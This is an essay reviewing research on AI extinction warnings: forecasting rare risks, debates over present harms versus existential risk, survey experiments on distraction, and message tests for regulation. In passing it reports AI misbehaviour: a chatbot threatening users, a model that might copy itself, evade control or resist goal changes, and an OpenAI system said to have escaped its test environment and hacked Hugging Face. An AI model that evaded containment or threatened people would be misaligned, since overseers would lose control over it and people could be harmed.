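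Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of rare disasters are reliable. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would badly exaggerate very rare dangers. To tell this forecaster from a perfect one by their scores with 95% confidence, an examiner would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. But a forecaster who says zero and is wrong even once can incur an infinite penalty. Forecasters therefore have a reason to overestimate the probability of rare disasters, and in practice their scores would not reveal it.

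The table compares these estimates with the earlier benchmarks, taking eight billion deaths as the loss.

| Probability of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 100 trillion | Same expected loss as NASA's target for the shuttle | 0.00007 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's comparison with airlines | 800 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | About 30 million |
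| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | 240 million |

The disagreement among forecasters weakens Price's argument less than it first seems to. The median superforecaster's estimate could be ten thousand times too high and still exceed his airline standard. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object, rightly, that dividing a made-up number by ten thousand doesn't make it reliable. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is below 1 in 10 million either. Price points out that a government that does nothing is still making a choice, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to go on. He calls the difference between their case and AI one of degree, but it is a large difference, because the engineers had data on real seals and nobody has data on an AI that is more intelligent than people.

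Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious about their own predictions. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about something without precedent. They decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is the opposite of Price's rule, but the two are compatible if a government uses Price's to decide whether to investigate a danger and theirs to decide whether to ban something.

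They are more convincing about the limits of what a government can learn from a probability. Price's answer to Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities may not be tiny. That answer is incomplete, because the stakes are so large that they outweigh every other consideration anyway. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify halting AI altogether. A p(doom) also doesn't show which policy would lower it. A reader's comment under the essay explains part of the difficulty. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody will try to deflect it, but there is no AI without human activity, so anyone who states a p(doom) has already guessed how people will respond to the danger.

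They advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also write that if they believed a forecast of machines matching human intelligence before 2040, they would support making a safe transition a global priority. That forecast defined intelligence by graduate exams, which they considered far too weak a test. Their position therefore depends more on how capable AI becomes than on anyone's p(doom), and researchers can measure capability.

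### Common causes and common remedies

*Nature*'s editors treated attention to extinction as attention taken away from people harmed by AI today. In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connelly replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the two are connected. If addictive apps are worsening a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Price later cited Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's observation that decisions about a technology today may limit people's later choices about it.

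Brauner and Chan (2023) made this case in more detail in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time*. Both had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They argued that present harms and extinction risk share some causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, an American health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, used AI risk profiles that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud.

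They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Audits support their argument best because auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and the same legal right to inspect a company's systems could let them check whether a model can copy itself or evade control.

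The other examples are less convincing. The health algorithm and a rogue superintelligence would both have a badly chosen goal, but the hospitals could change the algorithm's goal once somebody noticed the problem. People who fear extinction worry about a system that would prevent such a change. Governments that monitor large uses of computing power might spot a dangerous new model, but they would probably have missed the Dutch system, because sorting tax files by risk doesn't need much computing power. Brauner and Chan admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

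Some defenders of the warnings go further and say that nearly anything that helps with extinction risk also helps with present harms, or at least doesn't worsen them. They say that halting the development of more powerful AI would give people more time to deal with both, and they doubt that fixing today's harms one by one would prevent extinction. The *Noema* essay claimed the reverse, that work on present harms would also guard against extinction. Neither side has shown that its own programme covers the other's, though it is convenient for each to believe so.

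### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects the two concerns more closely. In the usual picture, which she calls decisive risk, a superintelligent system causes an existential catastrophe in one sudden event. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that no single emission matters much.

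Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, hackers have taken over household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

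On this account, someone who works on misinformation or surveillance is already working on existential risk, so warnings about extinction need not compete with that work. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so it is evidence that shocks spread, but not that a collapse would be permanent. She also says nobody has worked out where the critical thresholds lie or how to measure how the harms combine. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing precedents applies at least as strongly to her scenario.

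The theory also covers only some present harms because, as Kasirzadeh notes, not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring program that denies a few thousand people a job is unjust even if it never contributes to the collapse of civilisation. A government that addressed AI's harms only as steps towards collapse might ignore such a program.

### Defining safety by catastrophe

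If the two concerns overlap this much, it may be a mistake to reserve the word "safety" for one of them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it is. They want AI safety to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they say many researchers and organisations limit it in practice to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Kirk-Giannini takes catastrophic risk seriously, having co-written a survey of the arguments for it.

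They think the narrow definition makes the field worse at reducing harm. It gives work on present harms low priority, however useful that work is, and keeps the people who do it out of policy discussions. It also hides connections between harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. And it rewards researchers for how they describe their work. Of two papers reporting similar experiments on a current model, only the one that includes speculation about future models counts as safety research. Like earlier critics, they worry that the narrow definition helps companies resist effective regulation.

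Some people will worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it reduced harm the most, which they suspect it would not. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, since a field that ranks all projects by how much harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one that ignores some projects. But it assumes that people can do the ranking, and funders would still disagree about that under the broader definition. A funder who multiplied deaths by probabilities, as in the *Challenger* sum, would give nearly everything to preventing extinction, while one who distrusted all such probabilities might give it almost nothing.

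Their practical proposals don't depend on settling it. They want research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms to be presented at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### Where the two still compete

Researchers have made little use of the overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, had a language model score how much each dealt with the other field, and checked 272 of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning the papers neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. Only 59 papers did both. Much of this may be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on a technical flaw in a model has little reason to discuss labour rights.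 But the two fields study many of the same problems, including misleading benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and weak governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found conflicts. Methods that stop a language model from producing toxic text can bias it against marginalised groups. Making a system both resistant to attack and protective of privacy is harder than achieving either alone. The sharpest conflict is over whether to release models openly. Keeping them closed hinders criminals but, as the *Noema* essay warned, also makes monopolies harder to prevent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out cases where one side's gain is the other's loss, so their study cannot show how common those cases are.

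Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk also need different kinds of oversight. She compares oversight of decisive risk to nuclear non-proliferation, with emergency plans and central monitoring of the most advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each watch their own sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across the banking system. She recommends using both kinds of oversight, though a government would have to fund them both.

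Price concedes that time and money are limited, but he thinks this is a reason to plan for short-term and long-term risks together and avoid inefficient specialisation. He cites Henrik Sætra and John Danaher, who make similar points. Joint planning would avoid some duplicated work. But a regulator with the budget for twenty evaluators would still have to decide how many should test whether models can help people make bioweapons and how many should look for biased hiring software.

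## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

If worrying about extinction leaves people less able to worry about other things, reading an extinction warning should make them less concerned about present harms such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people and found no consistent drop in concern. The idea that people have a limited capacity for worry predates the dispute about AI and comes from research on climate change.

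### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about the environment drops when another fear grows. Researchers call this the finite pool of worry.

Much of the early evidence came from recessions. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes an analysis of surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall during economic distress, and a rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review similar findings from Britain and the United States, as well as a study of Argentine farmers in which more worry about the climate went with less worry about politics. But a limited capacity for worry may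 not be the only cause of the declines during recessions, since a government short of money may also talk less about expensive climate policies, which could make voters less concerned.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a better test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% Covid-19. Yet people were talking about the climate much less. The share of British tweets containing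 the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to Covid-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not, which suggests that attention is finite even if worry is not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), the group's earlier poster on the study, reports that people who grew more worried about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, measured the loss of attention on Facebook, where Americans' sharing of climate content fell by 80% in spring 2020.

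Some results do support a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets and found that people expressed less fear and anxiety about the climate when Covid-19 surged, especially in 2020. This result may differ from the surveys because tweets record only what people choose to say in public. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read a mention of Covid-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. Neither crisis had directly affected the participants. So a competing threat might weaken support for a policy even where it doesn't reduce worry.

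Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023 shows that people can worry about a distant threat in the middle of a war. About 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49% were rather or very worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change. But without a matching survey from before the invasion, these figures cannot show whether that worry had fallen.

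### What the hypothesis predicts for AI

The finite pool of worry theory implies that people who read warnings about extinction from AI will become less concerned about bias, fraud and lost jobs. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, published in 2026, describes some rival theories. One is affect generalisation, in which worry spreads from one danger to others, so extinction warnings would increase concern about present harms. Another is rational prioritisation, in which people facing an acute threat deliberately give chronic problems a lower priority and tolerate them for a while. If attention is finite but worry is not, people would stay as concerned about bias as before but rank it lower or talk about it less.

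The climate research is an imperfect guide to which of these will happen. It mostly deals with cases where concern about an immediate danger, such as unemployment, crowds out concern about a more distant one. The distraction hypothesis is that the reverse happens, and concern about a speculative catastrophe crowds out concern about harms people can already see. The usual version of the theory implies that fear of losing a job to AI should make people worry less about extinction.

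Whether the two threats are related probably also matters. Sisco and colleagues found that as tweets and news articles focused more on Covid-19, they focused less on climate change and terrorism but more on the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic affected directly. Extinction warnings and biased hiring software both involve AI, so someone alarmed by one may become more interested in the other.

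### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and nobody took part in more than one study. Each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three studies.

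Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. The second read five about immediate risks, which critics of the warnings call present harms, and the third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

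In Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The researchers called this measure capability, but realised that the ratings might reflect both how likely a problem was and how bad it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in Study 3, partly to see whether the earlier results would replicate.

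In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and thought existential outcomes were less likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people were "much more worried" about present risks. The three ratings don't quite show that, because none of them measured worry, and people can be very worried about a disaster they think is unlikely.

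The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Testing many hypotheses will produce some low P values by chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they also reported P values adjusted for this.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
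|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
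| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, as intended. If the headlines also drew concern away from present harms, the remaining rows should show falls, but six of the seven results are rises. The clearest is in Study 1, where the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, as affect generalisation predicts. That rise was smaller in Study 3 and was not significant after the adjustment, so the evidence that worry about one risk spreads to others is also weak.

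The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, whose adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the medical ethicists' worry about contrast is right, a fall would be expected on this measure, because people who see present harms as trivial beside extinction would still expect them to happen but would rate them as less significant. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found no fall.

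### How much distraction the results rule out

Study 3 could have missed a loss of concern, because a result that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a sizeable effect. On impact, the change was +0.11 (P = 0.45), which implies a standard error of about 0.145 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40 (the intervals here are this report's calculations from rounded figures). Extinction headlines therefore probably did not lower the average impact rating by more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

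The same calculation gives −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability. Even the largest losses in these ranges are small, but the headlines had no large effects on anything. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks by only 0.31 on the ten-point scale, and a loss of 0.11 for immediate risks would be about a third as large. The study therefore rules out a collapse in concern about present harms, but not a modest shift in concern from present harms to existential risks.

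Study 2's estimate for impact lies well outside the interval from Study 3. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because an unusual result is more likely to turn up in a table of ten. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, with an interval from −0.36 to +0.05. If we trust both studies equally, no effect and a loss of a third of a point are both possible.

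The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks and one about immediate risks. People in Study 3 rated every statement, so the control group read a whole list of possible catastrophes in the questionnaire. This may have made present harms look smaller to them too and hidden a difference between the groups. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could at least compare the British and American answers.

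Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes across the three studies, including whether people supported or signed a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI governance. But the article evaluates the distraction hypothesis only on capability, likelihood and impact, and gives no figures for petitions or governance. Those figures would be more useful to a legislator than a rating of AI's capability, particularly since Genschel's experiment found an effect on support for climate policy. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes by impact, which comes closer to measuring salience than separate ratings do, but the article doesn't report separate results for the rankings.

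### Reactions and later studies

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, responded to the study by saying he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, quotes him at length. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments did not persuade him. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy, and he thought neither had happened. As evidence on coalitions, he said the AI safety and AI ethics camps had benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

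The blogger, who sides with people worried about extinction, calls the findings "rather definitive" and argues that concern about present harms instead distracts from extinction risk. He says many people in Washington have become hostile to the word "safety" because they associate it with AI ethics, which makes it hard to get them to listen to warnings about extinction. He adds that they engage willingly once someone has had the chance to explain. He offers no data for this. One reader pointed out that the study's conclusion covers only the effect of extinction warnings on concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did show one group headlines about immediate risks, so their data could help show whether such headlines reduce concern about extinction, though their article does not discuss this.

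Another reader suggested that the result may hold only for people with a passing interest in AI, since those firmly in one camp often dismiss the other. If true, this is a serious limitation, because the people who write bills and run foundations have often spent years in one camp, and reading five headlines would be unlikely to change their views in either direction.

Few later studies of how people respond to extinction warnings have measured whether the warnings reduce concern about present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions, a much stronger exposure than five headlines. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 96% agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a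 global priority. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. But the survey covered only existential risk, so it did not show whether attendees became less concerned about bias. It also had no control group, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public. Message tests, such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), compare how persuasive different warnings are and don't measure whether the warnings reduce concern about other harms.

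### What a headline experiment cannot show

Each participant saw the headlines once, while newspaper readers in 2023 saw extinction warnings for months. Repeated warnings might reduce concern about present harms even if a single reading does not, or people might get used to them. The climate research gives some reason to expect stable opinions. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so even a pandemic could not displace it. By 2024, most people had been thinking about AI for much less time than about climate change, which should have made their opinions on AI easier to change. That makes the small effects in Study 3 a little more reassuring.

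A bigger difficulty is that survey respondents can rate both bias and extinction eight out of ten, while a Senate committee with time for one more hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to prioritise. To test the argument from scarcity, researchers could ask people to divide £100 million among several AI problems after reading different headlines. Even if extinction headlines moved £10 million away from work on bias, people's ratings of bias might not change. Ideally, the participants would be officials, editors and grant-makers, because their choices decide what gets attention.

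In the university's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The article's title makes a stronger claim. Many critics were describing institutions, and some still are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

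AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives an example of the change critics have in mind. It says that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of existential risk. This could have happened without any member of the public becoming less worried about bias. The distraction hypothesis also requires attention to present harms to fall, and von der Leyen could add extinction to the list of risks without removing any others.

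## Tests of which warnings win support for regulation

Even if extinction warnings don't make people less worried about bias, they could still be a poor way to win support for AI rules. Researchers and campaigners have run message tests, which compare how people respond to different wordings or themes. The results depend heavily on what the warning is compared with. People who read about a possible AI catastrophe support regulation more than a control group does, but when people choose between warnings about different AI harms, extinction tends to come last.

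### Why fear may not lead to support

In the most reliable kind of message test, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different text, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in their answers must come from the texts. In other tests, everyone compares the messages directly or turns a dial up and down while listening to a speech.

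A message can frighten people without persuading them to support a law. Someone who starts to believe that AI might kill everyone may also decide that no government could prevent it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analysed survey answers about EU rules, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current policy was adequate. A frightened person who assumes regulators are already dealing with the problem has little reason to ask for more regulation.

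Stated support is also different from action. In two experiments with nearly 15,000 people, chatbots changed opinions and raised the share of people who signed real petitions by almost 20 percentage points, but their effects on opinions did not correlate with their effects on behaviour.

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Most psychological research on fear appeals concerns health. An advert against smoking, for example, might show a diseased lung and give a helpline number. The lung conveys the threat, which is how bad the harm is and how likely the viewer is to suffer it. The helpline conveys efficacy, the sense that an action would work and that the viewer could take it. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, find that fear appeals have a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one when the message also conveys efficacy. Researchers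 disagree about whether fear without efficacy backfires or just persuades fewer people.

By this standard the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is only half a fear appeal, because it names the worst possible threat but proposes no remedy. Ordinary readers can also do much less about superintelligence than smokers can about cigarettes. But efficacy doesn't always matter most. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people. Some stressed that action works, but those that stressed the issue's social relevance were best at getting people to share news articles.

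### Fearful and hopeful articles about catastrophe

A University of Oxford student applied these ideas to AI in an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation. One group served as a control, and the other three each read a different article about how future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

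The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated existential risk seven out of seven, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found the article less credible, which may have limited its effect.

The student also asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, the hopeful one most, but the differences between them were small enough to be chance. People who felt more fear were more supportive. The hopeful article was less frightening but did not raise support any less, at least partly because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work.

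For a six-month pause on some AI development, however, the frightening article increased support the most, and feeling hopeful made people less likely to want one. This may be because people accept an ordinary regulator whenever they think it would be useful, but accept a pause only if they are afraid.

The student admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also admitted to writing only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles may explain the results. Readers' feelings were not randomly assigned, and a person who is easily frightened might favour regulation anyway. Even so, the study is the most direct evidence that a warning about catastrophe can increase support for regulation. It doesn't show whether an article about lost jobs would have increased support more, because every article was about catastrophe.

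Two weaker studies had similar results. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* found that media items made Americans and Dutch people more aware of the risk, and that people with heightened awareness widely supported government involvement. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people how much a text changed their views encourages them to report a change.

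### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues compared six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each theme. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

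They used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A person saw each message about three times, grouped with different messages each time. This method prevents people from giving everything a high score, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

The theme of a message mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

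Maximum difference scaling measures only how messages compare with each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to support regulation. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction messages increased support, reduced it or had no effect. The data therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

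The study also didn't measure action. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose the messages they found compelling. The researchers' own focus groups suggest that people can find a message compelling without acting on it. People in those groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

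Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health would have had an average score without one message that did very badly, in which someone describes a chatbot therapist that made them doubt what was real. Better writing might have improved the result for extinction too.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation doesn't fit the results very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, yet both themes did better than extinction. The third fits better, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and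 most parents can imagine losing a child.

The researchers use the same point to answer a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though its subject was an existential threat. They argue that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and that millions remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings might become more persuasive once AI has done something frightening enough for people to use as a reference.

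Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to test how messages about different harms affected people's intentions and "tangible actions" such as signing a petition. It ran the trial on 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers all of them, so it doesn't show how many of those who read about extinction signed.

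This is better evidence against the extinction theme than the American ranking, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages and registered their plans in advance. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on a march against AI in London, Social Change Lab also found in this trial that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but not the one that made them most willing to act.

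Results were similar in the two tests for warnings about extinction, but differed on which alternative worked best. Warnings about jobs did best in America but only moderately well in Britain, where warnings about the environment did best. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental warnings. A campaigner who used the most successful warnings from either test might get a different result in another country or a year later.

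### What people object to

Rankings don't show why people dislike a message. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed. The percentages below are of that group, and one person could give several reasons.

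| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. The comparison shows how serious the signatories think the danger is, but it can also lead readers to rank AI against dangers they already take seriously. Others mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

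Some people who rejected the statement about extinction still wanted action. One said AI should be "carefully used and monitored", and another was more afraid of governments using it on their own people. They might have supported a statement about severe harm in general, but Rethink Priorities did not test one.

The survey is from 2023, and some of the objections are now outdated. One person dismissed the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation, and another because AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". The reasons people give in a survey are also not always their real ones, so answering an objection may not change anyone's mind. More than a fifth of those who disagreed said that AI was not a threat yet, and a real incident might persuade them when an argument would not.

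### A real incident in the script

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when researchers added such an incident. The American opinion research firm played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August.

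The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI system had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

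Besides the story, the second script also admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious gives no numbers for the effect or the size of its groups, so the result is more useful as an idea to test than as a measurement. Still, it fits the explanation that people struggle to engage with a danger that has no precedent.

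Engagious also recommends that speakers begin with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophes, and finally what the government should do. Engagious believed before the tests that familiar problems would give a speaker enough credibility to introduce unfamiliar ones, and its report describes no script that opened with catastrophe. The order may well help, but these tests can't show that it does. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups the same paragraphs in different orders.

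The finding that matters most for policy comes from the first round. Participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- federal tests of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

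Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice concerns whether people believe action can work as much as which harms to describe.

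### A full hour on extinction

All these tests used short messages, which may put warnings about extinction at a disadvantage. Anyone can understand in one sentence how AI might take their job, but the argument that a machine might kill everyone needs several steps. The Harvard event in March 2026 gave that argument about an hour. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and took questions.

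*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight did not change theirs.

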